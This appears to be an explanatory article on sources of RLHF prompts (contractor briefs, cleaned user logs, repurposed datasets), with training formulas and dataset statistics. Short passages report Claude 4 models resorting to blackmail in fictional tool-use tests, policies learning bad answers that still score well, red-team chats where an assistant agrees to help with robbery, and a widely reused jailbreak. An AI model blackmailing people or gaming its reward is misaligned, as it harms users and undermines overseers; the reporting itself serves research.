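# Sources of RLHF prompts: contractor-written prompts, logged user queries and repurposed datasets

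## What do prompts do in RLHF, and where do they come from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and at that point it tends to continue a question with more questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant in a phase called post-training. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as now one of several parts of post-training, alongside newer methods in which a program checks the answer to a maths or coding problem.

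In RLHF, a prompt is the input that the model answers during training. It can be one message or a whole conversation up to the point where the model must reply. RLHF needs people to write the prompts as well as people to judge the answers, and the writers' reasons for writing them affect what the model practises.

### Three stages and their prompts

Most later RLHF recipes adapt the one that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Its three stages use separate datasets of about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, and differ in what they require people to do.

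The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Paid workers, whom the paper calls labelers, read a prompt and write the answer they would want the model to give. The model then learns to imitate those answers word by word. Lambert explains that developers normally mask the prompt during this step, so that the model is trained to predict only the reply.

Next comes the reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number in place of text. Here the labelers write nothing. They see several answers to the same prompt, all produced by a model, and rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Training pushes the reward model to score the chosen answer above the rejected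 one by minimizing, on average over all pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result of $\sigma$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer $y_c$. The loss is small when that probability is high.

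In the reinforcement learning stage, the training program picks a prompt at random, the model (now called the policy) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the program picks another prompt. People don't need to write or rank answers to these prompts, so a developer can in principle use any text that looks like a request, provided that the reward model can score the replies.

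Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Its training prompts are therefore those in the preference dataset.

### How the mix of prompts sets the weights

The reinforcement learning stage tries to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

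$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $D$ is the prompt distribution, the mix of prompts in this stage, including the share of each kind of request, and $x \sim D$ is one prompt drawn from it. $y$ is the policy's answer to that prompt, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for it. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one produced by SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for possible answers have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only imitates human judgement, and a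 policy trained on its scores without the penalty will learn to produce bad answers that still score well.

$D$ sits outside everything else in the formula, and it is easy to skip over. Sort the prompts into kinds, say coding questions, requests for stories and requests for medical advice. Let $w_k$ be the share of kind $k$, and $J_k(\pi)$ the average of the bracketed quantity on prompts of that kind. The whole objective is then just

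$$\sum_k w_k\, J_k(\pi)$$

A kind of request that makes up 40% of the prompts gets 40% of the weight in the RLHF objective, regardless of how many users will make that kind of request. If a kind of request never appears in the prompts, the objective doesn't depend on how the policy handles it.

A toy case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model can choose only one thing, a single answer length $L$ that it must use for every request. Short factual questions are best at 100 words and stories at 1,000, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best length. If questions make up a share $p$ of the prompts, the average loss is

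$$p\,(L-100)^2 + (1-p)\,(L-1000)^2$$

which is lowest at $L = 100p + 1000(1-p)$, the weighted average of the two ideal lengths. With 80% questions and 20% stories the model settles on 280 words. With 30% questions and 70% stories it settles on 730. Nobody's taste has changed between the two runs, and no judge has made a mistake, yet the answer has moved by 450 words. Nor is 280 words much good to anyone: it is nearly three times too long for a question and barely a quarter of a story. If a developer trains on the 80/20 mix and the users turn out to be 30/70, the average loss is 372,600, against 170,100 for a model trained on the right mix.

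Real models escape most of this because they read the prompt before they answer. A model that can tell a question from a story can give 100 words to one and 1,000 to the other under either mix. The mathematics agrees. Lambert works through the standard derivation, which rearranges the objective until, for each prompt separately, it becomes a distance between the policy and one particular distribution over answers. The best policy brings that distance to zero:

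$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. $D$ does not appear in the formula, so a perfectly flexible model trained all the way to the optimum would answer a given prompt the same way under any training mix that gives that prompt some weight.

No real model is perfectly flexible, and no training run reaches the optimum. A model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update made on one prompt can change its reply to another. Evidence is mixed on how far these effects extend.

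In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested what prompts do when the reward carries no information. They trained the open model OLMo 3 with random rewards between 0 and 1. With 100 maths prompts, its accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps, while its score fell from about 65% to 62% on a general-knowledge test and from about 79% to 77% on a test of instruction following. With 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects, all three scores collapsed. The damage was greatest in the subjects the prompts covered, but the model also saw each maths prompt far more often because that set was smaller, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of subject from that of repetition. It also used no human feedback. Lambert reports a similar but benign pattern in Tülu 3, another open model,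 which kept its other abilities largely intact after reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone.

Habits of style seem to spread more widely across prompts than methods for solving equations do. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing fondness for metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward meant for one optional personality, "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without those instructions. Some of the later spread probably came from SFT data, which included model-written answers that mentioned the creatures. Style may spread more widely because a turn of phrase fits almost any answer, unlike a method for solving equations.

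The formula also doesn't cover requests that training never included. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios where they acted through software tools. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the larger cause was that the great majority of the data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. That data had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. The bad behaviour fell substantially when the team added descriptions of irrelevant tools to existing harmlessness prompts and varied the background instructions, while keeping the users' requests the same.

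The same work suggests that well-chosen prompts of one kind can sometimes make up for a lack of another, so prompts may not always have to match the model's intended use. The team also fine-tuned a model on chats in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these chats improved the test results as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. However, this was supervised training, not reinforcement learning.

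### Who writes the prompts, and who judges the answers

Prompts written by people reach a developer in three ways, which differ in who wrote the text and why.

A contractor-written prompt comes from a paid worker who follows the developer's brief. The worker wants nothing from the answer; the prompt exists so that a model can train on it. A logged query comes from a user of a working product, who typed it for some purpose of their own, and the developer kept it. A repurposed prompt comes from material that somebody collected for another reason, such as an exam-style benchmark, a web forum or an earlier preference dataset. (Language models now write many prompts as well, often starting from human examples.)

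Large developers mix these sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists public datasets, private datasets from third parties, synthetic data, and chats and coding sessions from users who sent feedback or otherwise allowed their use. It also lists data from employees' use of internal models, which is a kind of logged query from a rather unusual group of users. The summary doesn't give the proportion of each source, and it covers all of training, so the mix of prompts in the reinforcement learning stage remains unknown.

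A repurposed prompt can also be logged or contractor-written, because "repurposed" describes what a later developer does with a text, while the other two names describe how the text began. Clay and colleagues repurposed logged queries when they ran a version of their random-reward experiment with 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Developers also repurpose contractor-written prompts. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, takes 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic gathered from paid workers years earlier. The recipe leaves the old answers and preference labels out of the reinforcement learning and uses a publicly available reward model to score new answers.

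That example also shows that the writer of the prompt and the judge of the answer can be different. In Anthropic's original collection, the same worker conversed with the model and chose between two replies. In *Rufus-Air*, that worker is still the writer, but the immediate judge is a machine. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts in the comparison stage and contractors ranked the answers, so a dataset of "real user prompts" can contain no user's opinion of any answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what each customer had wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and they acknowledged that a labeler's reading could differ from the user's intention.

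It is unclear whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Lambert, relaying a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, asks whether people who judge answers to their own prompts might reward flattery. But splitting the roles is hard in a long conversation, because somebody has to pick a reply before the next message can be written, so a separate judge would have to be there in real time at every turn.

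### Coverage, quality and cost

Coverage is how much of what users will ask, including rare and risky requests, the prompts represent. It depends on the users one has in mind: the chat data behind Claude 4 covered chat well and tool use hardly at all. (Clay and colleagues use the same word for something else, the probability that a model already gives to good answers before reinforcement learning starts.)

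A good prompt is one the model can learn from. The request has to be clear enough for a judge to know what a good answer would be; labelers marked 7.9% of the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous. The judge also has to be able to recognize a good answer, so a prompt's usefulness depends on who or what is judging. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, prompts unlike those the reward model had learned from often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Leaving maths prompts in the RLHF stage lowered the score on AIME25, a competition-mathematics test, by 2%. Such prompts are still useful with a different judge, because a program can score them reliably by checking the final answer. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes using rule-based checks for maths prompts and a reward model for text and image prompts.

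Cost is what a developer spends to get one usable prompt into training. It includes checking and, depending on the source, the writer's pay, the work of obtaining users' permission and removing their personal details, or the price of someone else's dataset. If half of a batch fails the checks, each usable prompt costs twice what the developer paid per prompt. Labels are a separate cost that depends on the training stage. The same prompt needs a written answer in SFT, a ranking of answers for the reward model, and only the computing time to answer and score it in reinforcement learning.

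## What do contractors write when asked for prompts?

Logs from a working assistant are the best guide to what people ask, but a developer building its first assistant has none. A common solution to this cold-start problem is to pay people to write the first prompts.

OpenAI already had plenty of logged prompts for InstructGPT, but few contained an instruction, and it wanted a model that followed instructions. The logs came from customers who sent text to GPT-3 through its API, an interface that lets other companies' software use a model. GPT-3 had only learned to continue documents, so customers wrote the beginning of a document. Someone looking for a baby name might type a heading, two names and the number 3, and let the model continue the list.

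Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their labelers to write three kinds of prompts. For "plain" prompts, labelers made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For "few-shot" prompts, they wrote an instruction with several queries and the right response to each. "User-based" prompts had to match the uses that companies had described when they applied to join the API's waiting list. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague, general tasks. User-based prompts were as close as OpenAI could get to real demand at that point, although the applicants were describing plans for a product they had not yet used.

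OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could now give the model instructions, and their prompts soon replaced most of the labelers' work. The training sets for the published model show the handover:

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
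| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for SFT, 20% of those for the reward model and none of those for reinforcement learning.

The figure of 11,295 overstates how many ideas the labelers had. Suppose a labeler wrote the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and five tweets, each marked positive or negative. OpenAI could make five training prompts from this by hiding the answer to a different tweet each time and leaving the other four as solved examples. It also sampled different sets of examples for the same instruction. With two solved tweets in each prompt, the same five tweets yield 5 × 6 = 30 prompts, even ignoring the order of the examples. An instruction that produces 30 prompts gets 30 times the weight of one that produces a single prompt.

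The median contractor-written SFT prompt was 324 tokens long and the median answer was 18, compared with 67 and 39 for customers' prompts. Long prompts with very short answers are consistent with few-shot examples, such as a list of already classified tweets followed by one to classify in a single word. The model's first instruction-following examples were therefore probably quite different from the requests customers later made.

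### Chats written to a brief

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having crowdworkers chat with a model and ask it for help, for advice or to complete a task. The first model had no feedback training and behaved much like a plain language model given some sample dialogues with a good assistant, which was enough to get conversations started.

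The worker wrote a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and wrote the next message in response to it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, each with a longer prompt than the last.

For harmlessness, Anthropic ran a separate red-teaming task, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The instructions were titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", and workers chose the *more harmful* of two replies at each turn. Anthropic warned them that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpful task.

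Those choices affected the prompts as well as the labels, because the chosen reply became part of the next prompt. Helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-team conversations tended to get worse. By the third or fourth turn, a red-team prompt could easily include a reply in which the assistant had already agreed to help with a robbery. Such prompts were useful for studying bad behaviour, but they gave a model less practice at refusing a harmful request when it first comes up. Bai and colleagues thought the design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers pick the better reply.

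In total they collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons. The messages are short. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its own chat models, the average prompt is 17.7 tokens long in the helpful part and 15.7 in the red-team part. (These figures seem to count single messages, since whole conversations are far longer.)

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined what the workers had written about. The helpful conversations cluster around subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, and their characteristic words include "oregano" and "squash". The red-team prompts fall into ten groups, including theft, racist language, drugs, privacy and harmful pranks. The researchers also ran software on each part to sort the text into topics. The only topic the two parts shared was talk about the interaction itself, with words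 like "human", "assistant" and "help".

The brief largely determined what workers wrote about. It also affected which people the prompts mention: "old", "young" and "American" are overrepresented in the helpful part of Anthropic's data, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team part. Anthropic didn't ask for this difference, but workers trying to provoke offensive replies presumably mentioned the groups that offensive remarks are often about.

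Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, hoping that many people's intuitions would produce more varied data than a strict definition. The ten groups suggest that the data was varied. But some workers tried to attack the model by asking what it would write in alphabet soup, or "does time flow forward only, or does it move differently also?" Others asked about violent crimes. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the dataset has no label for severity, so all of these count equally. That seems a fair complaint about the brief, and an easy one to address, because workers could tick a box for severity while writing each prompt.

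Later in the project, Anthropic gave its regular workers more specific ideas. It suggested asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, pasting in a long document and asking questions about it, or requesting a friendly version of an angry email full of swearing. For red-teaming, it suggested pretending that the model had given useful tips on bank robbery the day before, or asking why machine screws matter when cooking pasta. Suggestions like these are a quick way to fill a known gap, but they also mean that some of the apparent variety in the prompts came from a few researchers rather than from the workers.

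Meta used a similar process on a much larger scale, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2*. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers from different versions of the model. Meta asked for a single choice rather than a ranking like OpenAI's, mainly to get more varied prompts, since annotators who didn't have to rank answers had more time to write prompts. Meta gave safety annotators separate guidelines and told them to concentrate on adversarial prompts. Its prompts averaged 31.4 tokens, and its conversations averaged 3.9 turns, compared with 3.0 for Anthropic's.

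Meta's annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers for SFT. The team had started with public instruction data, but found much of it too uniform and too low in quality for training a chat model. It replaced millions of those examples with 27,540 new ones and reports notably better results. Because the prompts and answers changed together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prompts.

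*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes much the same procedure with two changes. After choosing an answer, annotators could improve it by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. Meta also asked for more complex prompts each time the model improved, targeting the tasks it still did badly. The prompt distribution therefore keeps shifting towards the model's current weaknesses, which may not be what users ask for most.

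### Experts and rubrics

In the last two years, much of the commissioned work has moved from general crowdworkers to professionals. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

Josh Dzieza's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a Mercor project where several hundred people made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

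The list of criteria is called a rubric, and it explains why developers pay for so much work on one prompt. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is any good. A rubric splits that judgement into smaller, easier ones. Suppose a lawyer asks for a letter ending a commercial lease. The rubric might give four points for the correct notice period, three for citing the right clause, two for naming both parties and one for a suitable tone. A letter that gets everything right except the clause scores 7 out of 10. A person or another model can apply the same rubric to any number of letters.

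Rubrics change the prompt writer's role in judging answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to read every pair of replies themselves. An expert who writes a rubric sets the standard before the model answers, and someone or something else applies it. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody discussed why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text. His company sells this kind of work, so he has an interest in the claim, but the projects that Dzieza describes are consistent with it.

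Some projects accept only prompts that the current model fails, which workers call "stumpers". If every answer to a prompt earns full marks, the training algorithm can't use the scores to favour one answer over another. Stumpers are hard to write because models fail on unexpected tasks. A model that can solve advanced physics problems may tell a traveller to change trains between two lines that never meet. One retail specialist spent her time asking for inventory dashboards complicated enough to make the model fail.

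In the most elaborate projects, contractors build a fictional workplace, a process Mercor calls "world-building". A team of people from one profession gets email accounts, calendars and a chat application, and role-plays a real team until it has produced a hundred files or more. In one case, the files were about a mining company deciding whether to move into data centres. A second team then uses the emails, minutes and forecasts to write tasks that a model working inside the simulated company fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers. One worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on the fictional documents for several days in a row.

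This looks like the cold-start problem again. To train a model to do a consultant's job, a developer needs the kind of disorganized files a consultant works from. Real companies have good reasons to keep theirs private, so it is easier to invent a mining company than to persuade a real one to share its emails.

### What a brief can buy

Developers who commission prompts can choose the share of each kind of request rather than depend on what users send. About 27% of Anthropic's comparisons, for example, came from a red-teaming task it set up. Developers can also target professional skills. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relays reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard music students on composition and with former investment bankers on entry-level Wall Street tasks. Mercor and its competitors have also advertised for chefs, archivists, private detectives and, in one case, an expert on the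 humour of young North American teenagers.

Contractors also seem to write clearer prompts than customers do, by one measure. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers marked 5.1% of the SFT training prompts as ambiguous, against 7.9% of those for the reward model. Contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts, and customers wrote most of the reward model prompts. If each group's rate of ambiguity was the same in both sets, it was about 4.6% for contractors and 8.7% for customers. This estimate is rough because labelers didn't annotate every prompt for every property, and the sets may include many variants of the same clear instruction. But a difference in this direction is plausible, since contractors know that a stranger will have to work out what they meant.

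Real users often write vague prompts, and a model has to learn to handle them, so clear intent is not always an advantage in training data.

Contractor-written prompts are also simpler legally. The worker's contract can settle who owns a prompt and how the developer may use it, and the developer doesn't need permission from a product's users. Meta was able to state that its SFT data for *Llama 2* contained no Meta user data. However, a contractor-written prompt can still consist mostly of other people's text. Anthropic suggested, among other things, that its workers copy a Wikipedia article or a Reddit post and ask the model to rewrite it.

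### What paid writers miss

One aspiring screenwriter told Dzieza about recording a spoken request to a chatbot for a fitness plan while rattling pots and pans in the kitchen. The request and the noise were both plausible, but the screenwriter had no use for the plan, and so had no reason to consider whether it would work or to ask what someone following it would ask next.

Contractors find such needs harder to imagine when a project is secret. Katya never learned whose model she was training or what the project was for, and managers referred only to "the client". OpenAI's labelers at least had a summary of what future customers hoped to do.

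InstructGPT's data suggests that contractors write few sexual, violent or otherwise awkward prompts when they invent tasks for an employer, although customers do write them. Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, but only 0.9% of the SFT prompts. By the same arithmetic as before, contractors wrote practically none of the sensitive prompts. Anthropic's red-teaming shows that contractors will write such prompts if the brief asks for them, but a developer can only ask for the kinds of prompts it has thought of.

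The number of writers also matters. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which of them to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. This is a sensible way to get interesting prompts, though they probably won't be typical. They also discouraged repetition, and suspected that this pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations. None of the 28 regular workers they surveyed was 55 or older.

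OpenAI's team had about 40 contractors. If they shared the writing equally, each wrote around 165 of the reward model's training prompts, while each customer contributed an average of 5.35. A contractor's phrasing habits or preferred kinds of task can therefore affect the data much more than a customer's.

The pools are much larger now. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. But they don't stay long on a project. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, recalls being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. High turnover brings in writers with different ideas, but many of them are still learning the brief. The choice of supplier matters too. Meta found that data from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different model performance, though it didn't separate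 the effect of the prompts from that of the answers and labels.

Some contractors use chatbots to help write prompts, although the data companies strictly forbid it. The retail specialist who was trying to defeat a model with dashboards at first had eight hours for each task, but Mercor cut the limit to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer, pasted her prompts into Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change them so that the chatbots could not answer. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

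Dzieza gives no figure for how common this is. Staff at the data companies described filtering out AI-written material as a constant battle, so this worker is unlikely to be a rare case, but people who disguise their prompts as carefully as she does would be hard to count.

When contractors use chatbots, the harm depends on what the chatbot writes. If the prompt is masked in SFT, the model doesn't learn to copy its wording, so a task may still be good even if a chatbot helped to phrase it. The harm is greater if a chatbot also writes the ideal answer, which the model does learn to imitate, or the rubric, which determines what earns a reward. For prompts, the main problem is less variety. Hundreds of workers who ask the same two or three chatbots for ideas will probably get similar ones, and the developer will have paid an expert's rate for synthetic prompts that it could have generated itself.

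## How do logged user queries become training prompts?

Logs show what users actually ask for, but a raw log is a poor set of prompts. It contains phone numbers, the same text sent hundreds of times, automated messages, and requests from people who never agreed to help train a model. Ouyang and colleagues give a one-paragraph set of rules for turning customers' queries into InstructGPT prompts, and each rule prevents a specific problem.

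### Cleaning a log

OpenAI's customers could type text into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, or have their own software send it automatically, which engineers call production use. OpenAI took prompts only from the Playground, where a recurring notification told customers that OpenAI could use their data to train further models. Text in production often comes from a customer's own users, who would not have seen that notification. The drawback is that people in the Playground are often experimenting, and their finished products may send quite different requests.

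The next step is to remove personal data. OpenAI dropped prompts containing personally identifiable information from the training set so that the model would not learn customers' private details. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) likewise tried to remove every conversation containing such information from *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a public log of a million chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) kept these conversations in *WildChat*, a public log of about the same size, and removed only the personal details. They used software that recognizes names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses in at least ten languages.

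Deleting every prompt that contains personal details is safer than removing only the details, but it probably removes some kinds of request more than others, since people give personal details when they want help with a CV or a letter to a landlord. Removing only the details keeps the request but can leave it incomplete, such as a letter with no recipient. Neither method is reliable. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), WildChat's creators took steps to scrub personal information that their software had missed after other researchers alerted them to it.

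Deduplication comes next. OpenAI looked for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text and removed the repeats. In a playground, people often change the last line of a prompt and run it again. Chat logs also contain repeats because each request to the model usually includes the whole conversation so far. A conversation with three user messages therefore leaves three records, all containing the first message. Zhao and colleagues started with 2.7 million such records and matched the histories against each other to recover about 1.05 million conversations.

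A prefix check misses a duplicate prompt that differs only by an opening "Hi", and it can discard useful prompts that apply the same long instruction to different documents.

Some repetition comes from templates that many people copy. WildChat contains many instructions asking the chatbot to write image descriptions for Midjourney, a program that generates pictures. These instructions form their own cluster on the dataset map in *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs. Researchers who wanted to train on a pool of over 250,000 WildChat prompts removed about 70,000 near-identical Midjourney instructions. Otherwise, one narrow task would have made up as much as 28% of the pool.

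Duplicates in a log show how many people want the same thing, such as Midjourney descriptions. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left repeated and low-quality messages in their log to reflect real use, which makes sense for a dataset about how people use chatbots. In training, however, the ten-thousandth copy of a prompt teaches a model very little and reduces the weight given to other prompts.

OpenAI also capped each customer at 200 prompts. If 99 customers send 50 prompts each and one sends 10,000, the cap cuts that one customer's share of the prompts from 67% to about 4%.

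A cap on prompts per user cannot replace deduplication, because many users may send the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that 531 users had sent one popular jailbreak, a text meant to talk a model out of its rules, 2,337 times. Each user sent it between four and five times on average, so a limit of 200 prompts per user would probably remove few of the copies. Deduplication, however, would not limit one person who sends 10,000 different prompts on the same subject.

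OpenAI probably avoided much of the work of removing automated messages by leaving out production traffic. The public logs needed more of this cleaning. When Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of their messages into 20 clusters by topic, two clusters contained many messages built on the same template, which scripts may have submitted in batches. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used a later and larger release of WildChat. One cleaning step removed 3,099 IP addresses and their 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 per address, compared with 1.4 for the addresses that remained.

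Counting messages per address can miss a script that spreads its traffic over thousands of addresses, because it looks like thousands of light users. The later months of that log had huge spikes in both conversations and addresses. To avoid most of this activity, the researchers analyzed only conversations from before September 2024.

Finally, OpenAI divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets by user, so that no customer appeared in more than one. A customer building a tool to summarize restaurant reviews, for example, will send many similar prompts. If these were split between the training and test sets, a high test score may only mean that the model was trained on that customer's other prompts.

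The cap and the split both require the developer to know which prompts came from the same person, but privacy is a reason not to keep that information. OpenAI had user IDs. WildChat had no accounts, so Zhao and colleagues published a hash of each IP address, a code that is always the same for the same address but does not reveal it. They acknowledge that others could use the hashes to link one user's conversations. A hash is also an imperfect substitute for a user ID, because people in an office can share an address and one person's address can change during a conversation.

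### The public logs

Companies rarely publish their logs, so researchers who wanted real prompts had to run a chatbot themselves and give people a reason to use it.

People shared their conversations with WildChat in return for free access to OpenAI's models. From April 2023 to May 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities ran two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and paid for the answers. One chatbot used GPT-3.5. The other used GPT-4, and the team had to suspend it from July to October 2023 for lack of money. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish it. The conversations came from 204,736 IP addresses.

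*AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that free access without a login may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model's limits. Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, account for 30% of the addresses, which fits the suggestion about banned countries. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people reveal about themselves to chatbots, also warns that the set-up may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests.

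Zhao and colleagues used software to classify the English conversations in a sample of 1,000. It put 61.9% under creative writing or help with writing and only 6.7% under coding, although they had expected an audience from Hugging Face to ask a lot of coding questions.

LMSYS-Chat-1M leans towards coding. Zheng and colleagues collected it between April and August 2023 on a free website that offered 25 models. They think most of the site's roughly 210,000 users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use. To keep them coming back, the team ran Chatbot Arena and published rankings based on its votes. In Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer.

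About half of the million conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model and much weaker than GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are still valuable because a better model can write new answers to them. This works well for the first message in a conversation, but the prompt for a later message includes Vicuna's earlier replies, and the new model has to continue from them.

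LMSYS-Chat-1M leaves out the votes, but separate Arena releases include them. LMSYS (2023) published the first, which had 33,000 conversations from about 13,000 users, with outputs from 20 models. A more recent release has 128,287 comparisons, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. In both releases, each user judged the answers to their own prompts.

Arena is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. Its users still get free access to leading models, including some unreleased ones. In return, Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* gives it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to users' prompts, subject to any account settings it offers. The agreement also allows the companies behind the models to use those prompts to improve their products. According to its *FAQ*, Arena collects prompts even when a user chats with a single model and never votes. The terms forbid automated access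 and entering personal information, which addresses two of the problems in the older logs if users follow the rules.

### Guessing what the user meant

In an InstructGPT-style pipeline, a cleaned prompt goes to a labeler who doesn't know the user who wrote it. One prompt in WildChat reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". The user may have wanted to know what to inspect, what to pay or how to get the engine running. The labeler has to choose one reading before ranking the answers, and the ranking then trains the reward model as if the user had intended that reading.

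Suppose 60 of every 100 people who send this prompt want a checklist for inspecting the car and 40 want a fair price, but every labeler assumes they all want the checklist. The checklist wins every comparison, and 40 people get the wrong answer. Hiring more labelers would not help, because they would all make the same guess.

The usual checks would not reveal that labelers had misread what users wanted. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but two labelers can misread a prompt in the same way. OpenAI also tested the model on labelers who had produced none of its training data. They preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, but they also had to guess what the users wanted.

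Labelers could not see how anyone would use an answer. A violent paragraph, for example, might be an attack on someone or a scene in a novel. Early in the project, OpenAI asked labelers whether answers were potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation.

InstructGPT's labelers skipped the most unclear prompts. Doing so avoids some wrong guesses about what the user meant, but it also removes the cases where the model could have learned to ask. A follow-up message sometimes clarifies the request, but about 59% of WildChat conversations end after one exchange.

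The same gap exists in current products. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read some users' chats with Gemini, assess whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which is good for privacy but gives the reviewers less information to work with.

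Even a perfect reading of a prompt might not serve the person who receives the answer. Many of OpenAI's customers were building products for other people. Ouyang and colleagues note that such a customer might want a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible, which those users may not want.

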